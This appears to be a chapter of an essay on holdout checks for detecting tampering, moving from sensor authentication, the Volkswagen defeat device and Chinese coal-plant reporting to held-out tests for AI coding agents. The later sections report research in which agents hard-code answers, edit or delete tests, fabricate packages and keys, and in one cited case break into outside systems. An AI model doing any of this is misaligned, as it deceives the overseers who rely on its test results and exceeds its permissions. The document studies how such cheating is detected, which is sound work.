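When the worker measures the level again at 13:00, the operator can estimate the 12:49 level from both exact measurements, which reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 cm. The false reading is now two standard deviations from that estimate instead of less than one, so she has reason to look at it again.

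Porzio and colleagues analyse both effects in a more general system, where the estimate also uses the cheap readings. They show that an accurate reading makes a later attack less harmful and easier to detect, and that both benefits fade with time. They prove one result for systems with many variables and the other only for systems with one.

It is less clear whether revising old estimates helps detect a false reading. Revision makes the estimates more certain, which should expose the false reading, but it also smooths away unusual readings, including the attacker's, which shrinks the remaining mismatch. Porzio and colleagues compared the detection statistics before and after revision, but their proof covers only a single variable. They describe simulations with more variables as promising and leave repeated attacks and repeated accurate readings to later work.

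Earlier research did consider repeated authentication. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) finds that occasional authentication limits the harm even if the attacker knows exactly when it will happen. With a suitable schedule, the attacker can't make the error in the estimated state grow without bound and remain hidden. The schedule doesn't have to be secret because the effects of false readings persist. An attacker who sends true readings when authentication is due can't instantly undo the false estimate he has built up since the last authenticated reading.

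*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) extends the rank condition to readings authenticated at different times. Suppose x₁ is a vehicle's current position and x₂ is the distance it covers in a minute at a steady speed. An authenticated position reading now gives x₁, and another a minute later gives x₁ + x₂. The two readings determine both unknowns, so one protected position sensor read twice can replace two protected meters.

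## Road tests of diesel cars and satellite readings of power plants

A pollution regulator often lacks both the trusted cases that the overseer of the vault programs could learn from and the laws of electricity that the grid operator could use. A car's emissions depend on hills, traffic and how warm the engine is, and the air above a power plant also contains pollution from other sources nearby. Two readings can therefore differ several-fold even without tampering. The regulator has to estimate the normal gap from comparison groups, such as other cars, other plants or other days. Such comparisons led to an investigation of Volkswagen that ended in a guilty plea, but for China's coal plants they produced a suspicion that is hard to assess.

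### Three diesel cars in California

To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emission limits on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the car drives through a fixed pattern of speeds while laboratory instruments analyse its exhaust. The main pattern, FTP-75, covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h. For the cars in this case, the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The laboratory instruments are the monitored sensor, because their readings determine whether the manufacturer may sell the car.

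Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, supplied the holdout in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They drove three diesel cars on public roads with a portable instrument attached to the exhaust. No American rule required such a test for cars. Regulators did check cars that had been in use for years, but on the same kind of rollers.

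The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work after European researchers found that diesel cars on the road exceeded their NOx limits by an average of four to seven times. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

The report calls the cars A, B and C. A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A stored NOx in a catalyst that it regularly had to purge, while B injected a urea solution that helps a catalyst break NOx down. C was a heavier car from another manufacturer, with a 3.0-litre engine and a urea system. The university later confirmed, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) gives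 the models as a Jetta and a Passat.

The table shows each car's average NOx emissions as a multiple of the limit.

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

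The engineers also drove car B nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but met the limit on flat stretches where the driver held a steady 120 km/h. A holdout reading taken only on those stretches would have agreed with the laboratory results.

### Honest reasons for a gap

A faulty portable instrument could have produced the mismatch, so the engineers took theirs to the laboratory of California's regulator, the Air Resources Board (CARB), and connected it to car B alongside the laboratory's equipment. Over FTP-75, the portable instrument measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's measured 0.018. A difference that small can't explain readings of 8 to 19 times the limit.

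That comparison also shows that a holdout sensor's usefulness depends heavily on where it is used. On the rollers, the portable instrument agreed with the laboratory because the car's exhaust really was clean there. Using it as a holdout in that room would have resulted in complete carry-over, however accurate the instrument was. Testers found the problem when they used the same instrument on the road.

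The road tests began with warm engines, whereas FTP-75 includes a cold start. Catalysts work poorly until they warm up, so this difference should have made the road readings lower. Diesel cars also periodically burn soot out of their particle filters, and this burn-off raises NOx. On three routes, car A emitted between 19% and 97% more NOx on the run with a burn-off than on the run without one, though rush-hour traffic probably contributed to the largest increase. Even without a burn-off, it emitted 32 times the NOx limit on the mountain road.

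The driving might simply have been harder than in the laboratory. Two of the routes make that unlikely:

- The city route in Los Angeles closely follows the one from which engineers originally developed the FTP cycle. Car A emitted 45 times as much there as in the laboratory, and car B 50 times as much. Traffic was slower than in the test, at an average of 24 km/h, but that is a small difference beside a factor of 50.
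- The laboratory also ran a more aggressive test, US06, whose average speed of 78 km/h matches that of the highway route. By the report's measure of acceleration, US06 is about twice as demanding. Car B emitted about 97% less than the limit on the rollers and eight times the limit on the highway, which is more than 200 times as much at the same average speed.

None of the cars displayed a fault, and Thompson and colleagues took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B weren't broken.

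### The car that did well

These checks did not rule out a serious innocent explanation, that diesel exhaust systems might not work well outside a laboratory. The European results suggested this. If ordinary diesel cars emit four to seven times the limit on the road, a car is about equally likely to exceed the limit whether or not its maker cheated, so merely exceeding it is almost no evidence of cheating.

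Car C was the evidence against this. It used urea, like car B, and its emissions stayed close to the limit on every route except the mountain road. (The report's summary describes emissions on those other routes as "at or below the standard", although the report's averages are 1.1 to 1.6 times the standard.) So at least one manufacturer could make the technology work in ordinary traffic.

Comparing the two urea cars also changes which of car B's results look suspicious. Measured against the limit, its 16 on the mountain road looks twice as bad as its 8 on the highway. Measured against car C, it's the other way round:

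| Route | Car B's emissions divided by car C's |
|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 7 |
| City, Los Angeles | 12 |
| Mountain road | 1.6 |
| City, San Francisco | 15 |

The mountain road climbs about 1,000 metres, and car C did badly there too. A long climb may well raise emissions even in a car that isn't rigged to pass tests, so a high reading there is weak evidence of cheating. A good urea system had no such trouble on the highway, so car B's reading there is stronger evidence, even though it is lower.

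The comparison group was only one car, Car C. It also drove its Los Angeles city route on a public holiday, when traffic moved more than 50% faster than it had for A and B, and it was never tested on CARB's rollers. Thompson and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to the three cars they tested.

A larger comparison group isn't always better, though. If the makers of some of the European cars had been tampering too, including those cars would have made tampering look normal. When an overseer uses a comparison group to estimate the expected relationship, they have to ask whether its members had the same reason to cheat.

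The engineers suggested, without accusing anyone, that car B might have a different catalyst material, a catalyst that was too small, or a different control strategy, or that it might inject less urea to make the tank last longer. The US06 result counts against a small catalyst, since the same catalyst coped with harder driving on the rollers. That leaves the control software, but software can also perform badly on the road because it is poorly designed.

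### How regulators proved it

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described what followed in a later notice of violation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for repairs. CARB tested repaired cars, found little improvement, and widened its tests until it could show that none of the suggested faults explained the emissions. The agencies then made it clear that they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

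The repairs tested the innocent explanations much more strongly than further road readings of the same kind would have. If a technical fault had caused the gap, repairing the fault should have closed it. Each failed repair also eliminated an explanation that Volkswagen itself had proposed.

On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to installing a defeat device, according to CARB's (2015) letter to the company. A defeat device is anything that makes a car's emission controls less effective in normal use than in the test. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that all three generations of the engine system had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests. The software detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions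 scandal*. On the road, these signs were missing, so the car used its ordinary calibration.

More laboratory instruments would therefore not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The portable one did because the software did not recognize a drive through Los Angeles as a test. Maxwell wanted to create the same situation with his hidden camera, but the engineers did not have to hide their equipment, which filled the back of the car.

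CARB wrote that Volkswagen's admission about its 2.0-litre diesels made it particularly interested in the company's 3.0-litre ones. It ran new screening tests alongside the standard cycles and, in November 2015, announced evidence of defeat devices in several 3.0-litre models. Later that month, according to CARB, Volkswagen and Audi officials told the agencies that the problem extended to every 3.0-litre diesel from model years 2009 to 2016.

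The settlements covered about 590,000 cars, according to the EPA. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty* lists the charges, which included concealing the cheating from regulators and destroying documents. Few mismatches between two sensors are explained this definitively.

### Coal plants seen from above

China's larger coal plants have monitors in their chimneys that measure sulphur dioxide every hour. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload such readings to public websites. On 1 July 2014, the maximum concentration allowed for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country. It fell to 50 in "key regions", populous and heavily polluted areas mostly around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas.

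Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared chimney and NASA satellite readings. The chimney monitors are the monitored sensors, since the limits apply to what they record. The satellite is the holdout because plant managers can't reach it and its readings didn't determine whether a plant complied.

The two instruments measure different things. A chimney monitor gives the concentration in one plant's exhaust, while the satellite gives the total amount of sulphur dioxide in the column of air below it, whatever the source. There is no reason for the two numbers to match, so the researchers compared how much each one *fell* after the deadline. They did this in four steps:

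1. They collected chimney readings from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016.
2. They averaged the satellite readings within 35 km of each plant.
3. For the comparison, they kept only the 35 plants that had at least half of the power-generating capacity in their circle, so that other power plants wouldn't swamp the signal.
4. They estimated the change after July 2014 in each set of readings, allowing for the season and for each plant's average level in each year. For the satellite, they also allowed for the weather and for missing data.

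Across all 256 plants, the chimney readings fell by 13.9%. At the 35 isolated plants they fell by 36.8%, while the satellite readings fell by 18.3%, about half as much. Splitting those plants by region gives a different picture. The table shows the estimated falls with their standard errors. (The figures are in log points, which overstate large falls: 50.9 log points is an ordinary fall of 40%.)

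| Region | Fall in chimney readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regions, new limit 200 | 32.5 ± 7.0 | 20.8 ± 7.4 |
| Key regions, new limit 50 | 50.9 ± 23.9 | −0.4 ± 10.0 |

In ordinary regions, the satellite registered about 64% of the reported fall. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the capacity in their circle, the reported and satellite-measured falls were almost equal, at about 27 each, as expected if other power plants were diluting the signal. In key regions, where the plants reported the biggest improvement, the satellite registered no improvement.

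### How strong is the mismatch?

The ordinary regions are the comparison group. If the 64% also applied in key regions, satellites should have measured a fall of about 33 where the reported fall was 50.9. The satellite estimate for key regions is uncertain, but its 95% range runs from a fall of 19 to a rise of 20, so a fall of 33 is well outside it.

However, the 33 is an estimate that depends on three other numbers, each with its own error. The key-region figures come from only 190 monthly observations, probably of about seven plants. In a rough calculation that treats all the errors as independent, the gap between the expected and observed satellite change is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The mismatch makes tampering more likely, but by itself it is much weaker evidence than it appears from the two rows of the table.

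The researchers also repeated the analysis with an invented deadline in July 2015, when no limit changed, so any apparent fall would be something like a false alarm. The satellite readings for isolated plants appeared to fall by 12.9, with a standard error of 15.4. The researchers call this very small, but it is 70% of the fall at the real deadline. Satellite readings can evidently drift a good deal without a change in the limit, at least over the shorter period used in this test.

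Karplus and colleagues examined several innocent explanations. Chimney readings from other high-emitting firms within 35 km showed no significant change after the deadline, which is evidence against the possibility that nearby factories polluted more and hid the plants' improvement. Results were also similar without the winter months, when heating might have interfered.

A large but steady background is harder to rule out. Before the deadline, the average chimney concentration in key regions was about half that in ordinary regions, 89 against 170, yet the satellite readings were slightly higher. The plants in key regions may therefore have contributed a smaller share of the satellite readings. If that share was half as large, the expected fall in the readings would be about 16 instead of 33, which is within the range the data allow. But large plants make up more of the key-region sample,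 which would increase the plants' share.

The simple average of the satellite readings in key regions was 19% lower after the deadline than before it, similar to the 16% fall in ordinary regions. But the two periods contain different mixtures of seasons, and pollution may have been falling from year to year for other reasons. The analysis gives each plant a separate level for each year, so its estimate depends on what changed during 2014. It found no sign of a drop *at the deadline* in key regions, but this doesn't rule out an improvement in their air over the following two years.

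Gaps in the plants' data provide some further evidence of misreporting. Plants sometimes stopped supplying data for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls weren't working properly. After the deadline, reported compliance in key regions improved substantially once the data resumed, while in ordinary regions it changed little. Repairs might explain part of this, but it isn't obvious why they would help only in key regions. Plants also had a motive to misreport, since the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit.

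Yet many plants in key regions reported that they were over the limit. Their own monitors showed them complying 100% of the time before the deadline and only about 50% afterwards. Managers who could falsify readings at will would presumably have chosen better ones. The researchers conclude that manipulation was plausible but far from universal.

They also mention that every chimney reading could be accurate. A plant might have shifted production from the units with monitors to dirtier units without them. The monitored concentration would then fall while the pollution stayed in the air.

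Distinguishing these explanations would take an investigation like CARB's work on the Volkswagens. Someone would have to visit the plants, test the monitors and look for unmonitored chimneys. The researchers suggest using satellite comparisons to alert officials to major cases of manipulation. That is a sensible use for a check of this strength, since a false alarm would lead to an inspection rather than a conviction.

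### Five days out of six

People can also cheat without tampering with the instrument. In the United States, many particle pollution monitors run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone who wants a good reading can pollute less on those days.

Using satellite measurements of particles in the air, Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) found that the air was worse on the five days in each six-day cycle when the monitors were off. The difference was statistically significant but small, averaging under 2%, and came from a temporary reduction in pollution on monitored days. It was largest when pollution was high and a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped cause the reduction.

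The gap of 33 log points over Chinese plants was not decisive, but a difference of less than 2% can be informative here because the expected relationship is much easier to establish. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, and the weather doesn't follow it. If nobody responded to the calendar, monitored and unmonitored days should have the same average pollution, so the unmonitored days are an almost perfect comparison group. With many places and years of data, even a small difference stands out from the noise.

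The ground monitors were accurate on the days they ran. A second monitor beside each one, running on the same schedule, would have given the same readings. The laboratory instruments that tested Volkswagen's cars were also accurate, but the cars behaved differently during the tests. In such cases, a useful holdout has to take its reading at a time or place that the polluter doesn't expect to count. For the air monitors, choosing the days at random and keeping them secret would have much the same effect.

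### When the road test becomes the rule

In response to its own on-road results, the European Union required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test from September 2017. A working group had considered laboratory tests with randomly generated driving patterns and road tests with portable instruments. ICCT (2014) collected on-road data from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and most of the European data came from members of the working group.

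Once a car's approval depends on the road test, the test is no longer a holdout, because manufacturers have a reason to design cars to pass it.

Building cars to pass a road test isn't necessarily bad for the air. The test covers a wide range of ordinary driving, so the most practical way to pass may be to build a car that is clean in ordinary driving. Cars A and B would have failed the European road test by a wide margin on every route they drove. Scoring the AI on a third camera could help the vault's owner in the same way that a road test could help the air.

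The regulator can no longer treat a pass as independent evidence, and the rule's allowance for excess emissions might leave a gap in the check. Even without cheating, a car's emissions vary with traffic and hills, and portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so the law has to allow some excess. At first it allowed 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit of 0.08 g/km, so a manufacturer could legally sell a diesel that emitted 0.168 g/km on the road. Investigators using a holdout can compare cars route by route, as they did with the two urea cars, without fixing a single margin in advance.

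The law also has to say which trips are valid. One condition limits the total climb to 1,200 metres per 100 km. The mountain road near Los Angeles rises about 1,000 metres in 59 km, which is too steep to qualify, so a car optimised only for the rule could emit any amount there and still pass. Software might also detect the test itself. The test equipment on cars A and B weighed about 150 kg and included a pipe attached to the exhaust, and a car could in principle detect either the weight or the pipe. To catch this, a regulator would need a new holdout, such as a roadside instrument that measures the exhaust of passing cars and plays no part in approving them.

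American regulators left manufacturers less certain about how their cars would be tested. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any car using driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. California announced similar tests for diesels. A manufacturer can also lose its approval over these results, so they aren't strictly holdout readings either. But a manufacturer that doesn't know the test conditions can't easily design a car to be clean only under them. This protection lasts only as long as the agencies keep varying the tests, because each test gives manufacturers a better idea of what the next might involve.

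## Held-out tests for coding agents

A manufacturer that knows the test cycle in advance can design a car around it, and a coding agent can similarly design a program around tests it can see. A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises programs. Developers typically give it a description of the program they want and a set of automated tests, and the agent works until its program passes. If the program is too long for anyone to read, those tests may be the only evidence that it works.

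The visible tests are the monitored sensor. For a holdout, developers write further tests, keep them from the agent, and run them on the finished program. Reward hacking in this setting means passing the visible tests without doing the task, for instance by copying the expected answers into the program or by editing the tests. Neither trick helps with a test that the agent has never seen, so researchers look at the difference between the two results:

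gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the held-out ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. Researchers disagree about how much of such a gap is evidence of cheating.

### Thirty programs built from scratch

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test checks all three in one query.

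The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. A search procedure repeatedly prompted each agent for a new version of the program. Two of the three procedures favoured the versions with the best visible scores.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks but did much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure. Models with better scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

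The gap was also larger for larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines. On tasks of over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The body of the paper gives 27, and specifies that this is for the worst tenth of runs, not the typical run. Size is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run (R² = 0.21).

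The clearest case of cheating came from a task to build a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table over the real compiler because it compared only visible scores.

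### Reading the code as well

Finding out how often a gap is due to cheating requires looking at the code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) did this in *EvilGenie* for 154 hard, contest-style programming problems. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025.

Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a file for its solution, a testing script and most of the test cases. It could edit any of these files, so cheating was easy. The researchers held back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, and didn't tell the agents. They also had AI judges read the finished programs and tracked edits to the test files. If any of these methods suggested reward hacking, a person reviewed the program.

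They expected correct programs to pass both sets of tests, hacks to pass only the visible set, and honest failures to fail the visible set. The table shows what happened on the 145 problems with sound tests, for all three agents together. (The paper gives percentages for each agent, converted here into numbers of programs.)

| Final classification | Passed both sets | Passed only the visible set | Failed the visible set |
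|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the testing script after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A heuristic here is a program that handles only some cases properly. For example, it might compute the answer for small inputs and print 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right.

Only four of the 262 honest programs that passed the visible set failed a held-out test, a false alarm rate of 1.5%. But hacks were even rarer, so the nine programs in the middle column include four honest ones and only two hacks. Nine further problems had faulty or overly strict tests, and agents cheated on those much more often. With these problems included, 14 programs passed only the visible set: seven hacks, three heuristics and four honest attempts. Each of the four honest programs failed just one held-out test,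 so the number of failures is also informative. An overseer who ignored single failures would miss some cheating, though, because agents often combine a real method with a few hard-coded answers.

Three heuristics, all written by Claude Code, passed both the visible and held-out sets. The researchers had drawn the held-out cases at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so if large inputs with an answer other than 0 are rare in that collection, both sets probably lack them. This is carry-over, and holding out more cases of the same kind would do little to fix it. In the only hack that passed both sets, Gemini had altered the testing script, but its program was correct anyway.

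Two hacks failed even the visible tests, because Claude Code had hard-coded only a few of the answers. (The paper's text mentions three such cases, but its figures imply two.) *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports many more failures of this kind. It collected attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to solve contest problems when it was free to edit the tests. In the evaluation data, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut, but only 333 of these passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Measuring only the gap between visible and hidden test results misses failed hacks, which earn no reward but do show what the agent is inclined to try.

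The AI judges did better than the held-out tests in Gabor and colleagues' experiment. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no hack that the researchers know of. They conclude that held-out tests added very little. The comparison somewhat favors the judges, because people only spot-checked the programs that nothing had flagged. Contest programs are also short, and the researchers cite another benchmark on which AI judges did substantially worse with code from real projects, where developers most need help.

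### Should honest work leave a gap?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the specification already requires the features to work together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. Every task also comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests. They conclude that a genuine solution should have a gap of zero.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, take the opposite view of ordinary programming problems. They write that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking, because honest mistakes have the same result. Two programs from their experiments illustrate this:

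- One program had to compute a sum from a list of numbers. The visible tests gave it the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 9, with the answers 6 and 14. The program returns 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for any other.
- The other had to work out how many seconds a character in a game spends poisoned, given the times of the attacks and how long each dose lasts. Its method is a general one, but it miscounts when doses overlap. For attacks at seconds 1 and 2 that each last two seconds, it returns 2 instead of 3. None of the visible tests had overlapping doses.

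Both programs pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs, but only the first was an attempt to exploit the tests. The researchers therefore had an AI monitor read each program before they counted it as a hack.

In their main experiment, the gap should be zero. The model plays Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to make a target, such as 57. It receives one file with the numbers and another with the test, and returns both. The visible result comes from the returned test, while the hidden check applies the same rules to the original numbers and target. If the model leaves both the test and the numbers alone, the two results must agree, so a visible pass with a hidden failure means it changed one of them.

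The expected gap therefore depends on how the two sets of tests differ. In Countdown they ask the same question, while SpecBench's held-out tests ask a harder one. Suppose that 95% of a program's features work, that faults strike features independently, and that a held-out test passes only if every feature it uses works. Without any cheating, the results would be:

| Features used in each held-out test | Visible pass rate | Held-out pass rate | Honest gap |
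|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 18 points |
| 7 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

This leaves out faults that appear only when features interact, which SpecBench's held-out tests check for. Even a program written without trying to game the tests can have such faults, so it can pass every visible test and still fail some held-out ones.

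SpecBench's results are also evidence against expecting a gap of zero. The compiler that Codex wrote before the lookup table had a gap of 10 points, although Zhao and colleagues call it genuine. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its separately written features couldn't share information. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking. When they sorted programs by type of failure, they found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that failures to combine features or handle unusual cases were much more common.

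The researchers also added combined-feature tests to the visible set. This should have shrunk the gap if agents had only lacked a reason to make the features work together. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of combining the features.

Part of the disagreement is over what "reward hacking" means. For a customer who wants a working database, the visible score is misleading whether the agent cheated or made mistakes, and the held-out score is a better guide in both cases. But an overseer who wants to know whether the agent *cheated* has to treat honest mistakes as false alarms. Redwood's function dataset had the same problem, since ordinary bugs made the tests disagree without any tampering.

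### A baseline from honest programs

To interpret the agent with 95% and 70%, the overseer can run an honest program on the same two sets of tests. Someone she trusts might write it from the specification without seeing the visible tests. The meaning of the agent's 25-point gap depends on how the honest program does:

| Honest program, visible tests | Honest program, held-out tests | Honest gap | Agent's excess |
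|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 points | 25 points |
| 96% | 90% | 6 points | 19 points |
| 94% | 71% | 23 points | 2 points |

In the bottom row, the harder tests account for nearly all of the agent's gap. In the top row they account for none of it, but that row can be misleading because SpecBench's reference programs pass every test by design, so their gap is always zero. They show that the tests are fair, but a better baseline would be the gap for an honest programmer about as skilled as the agent, who would also make mistakes.

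One honest program isn't enough to estimate a false alarm rate. Suppose the overseer collects 20 honest programs and 20 staged hacks, and 16 of the hacks have a gap of at least 25 points. If four of the honest programs do too, a gap that large has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 31%. If only one honest program does, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 64%.

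Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how high the false alarm rate can be. They trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty for suspected cheating, then had GPT-5.4 judge which of its passing programs were honest. In about 16% to 18% of all attempts, an honest program passed both the visible and the hidden tests. In another 9% to 12%, an honest program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Roughly 40% of honest programs that passed the visible tests would therefore have raised a false alarm, compared with 1.5% in EvilGenie. At that rate, even if every hack failed a hidden test, a failure would raise the probability of cheating from 10% to only 22%.

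Borrowing a baseline from another experiment is risky, as the difference between 1.5% and 40% shows. The prior varies just as much. When the prompt said to pass by any means and described hard-coding as acceptable, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 22% of its attempts at problems whose tests it couldn't edit, compared with 0.9% under a neutral prompt.

An overseer can also depend less on the baseline by holding out both fresh tests of single features, no harder than the visible ones, and harder tests that combine features. An honest agent should score almost the same on the fresh tests as on the visible ones. If the agent scores 95% on the visible tests, 94% on the fresh ones and 70% on the combined ones, it probably hasn't memorised answers but has written features that don't work well together. The lookup-table compiler would fail the fresh tests as well. As with EvilGenie's random split, though,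 a heuristic might pass the fresh tests, so she still needs the harder ones.

### Training on a single visible test

The gap can become enormous when developers train a model on its visible score. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this in a side experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, another small model. Each problem showed the model one test and kept the rest hidden. In training, the model earned 1 point for passing the visible test, minus a small charge for long code. The researchers ran the training ten times with a further penalty for suspected cheating and ten times without it. In general form, the reward was:

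reward = R − λψ

R is the reward for the visible result, and ψ is a monitor's score, between 0 and 1, for how much a program looks like cheating. The monitor is a probe that, like Redwood's, reads the model's internal activations. λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 the monitor has no effect on the reward, and with λ = 10 a program with ψ = 1 loses 10 points. The reward did not depend on the hidden tests at either setting.

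Without a penalty (λ = 0), seven of the ten runs ended with visible pass rates between 90% and 100%, including two at 98.3%. In each of the seven, the model passed every test on only one of the 60 evaluation problems (1.7%). Two other runs collapsed and solved nothing.

The difficulty of the problems alone can't explain gaps that large, because the penalised runs used the same model and problems. With λ = 10, the model passed every test on 28.5% of the problems on average, and nine of the ten runs had gaps of 33 points or less. The tenth had a gap of 85 points, so the penalty didn't always work.

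A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, because the gap can never exceed the visible pass rate and so is always small for an agent that fails nearly every visible test. The remaining run with λ = 0 is an example. It passed 8% of the visible tests and solved no problem completely. Jiang and colleagues labelled it "alive and honest" because their rule was based only on the size of the gap and whether the visible pass rate was at least 5%. They note that they don't mean the label as a claim about actual honesty.

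### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

Another way to avoid estimating a baseline is to set a task that no honest agent can complete. An honest agent's expected pass rate on the visible tests is then zero, so a pass is evidence of cheating even without held-out tests.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tried this with agents that prepare a computer to run someone else's software. He built small projects that need a package the agent can't legitimately get, for example because it sits on a private server. The tests can pass only if the agent invents a replacement or changes the tests. The agent SetupX, running on the model Qwen3.5 Plus, did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it. When its prompt forbade inventing packages, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. SetupX's own verification procedure marked most of the fabricated set-ups as successful.

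In a modified version of a real project, the tests needed a secret key that the agent didn't have. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up and changed the expected answer in the test to match.

Matter had more success with a simpler agent of his own, which had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models he tried cheated in any of 16 runs. Developers can therefore use impossible tasks to learn how an agent behaves when it is stuck and whether a remedy helps, but not to determine whether it cheated on a particular task that was possible.

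### Keeping the tests out of reach

These comparisons all assume that the agent can't access the held-out tests. If Codex had found SpecBench's held-out compiler tests, it could have added their answers to its table. The gap would then have almost disappeared, and the fake compiler would have looked better than the real one.

Agents sometimes go outside the systems they were given. Matter cites a case in which agents had tasks that were impossible under their configuration. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform.

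Leaving the held-out tests out of the prompt isn't enough to keep them hidden. Gabor and colleagues gave the agent no web search and added the held-out tests only after it had finished. They also put these tests in a separate file from the visible ones. Some hacks make the finished program read its answers from the visible test file, so if the held-out tests had been in that file, such a program could have looked up those answers too.

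The answers can also be somewhere that nobody thought of as part of the test. Gabor and colleagues mention agents that looked at later changes in a project's history while working on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bugs in real software projects. An agent that finds the official repair in that history can copy it and pass every test, visible or hidden. To prevent this, developers have to remove the later history before the agent starts. Developers can also leak information about the held-out tests by repeatedly using the scores to choose between agents, which gradually makes the tests a less reliable check.

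## Detectors kept out of training, and how often they can be used

How long a held-out check stays useful depends on what developers do when a model fails it. They might keep training the model until it passes, discard it and start another, or study the failure and change their methods. A later pass means something different in each case.

The choice matters a great deal for detectors of misbehaviour, which look for signs of cheating or deception in a model's answers, internal activations or written reasoning. The monitored sensor here is whatever grades the model in training, such as a set of visible tests. A detector is a holdout sensor only while its verdict does not affect that grade. The monitor that Jiang and colleagues used to reduce a coding model's reward was therefore not a holdout.

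### Discarding a model or training it to pass

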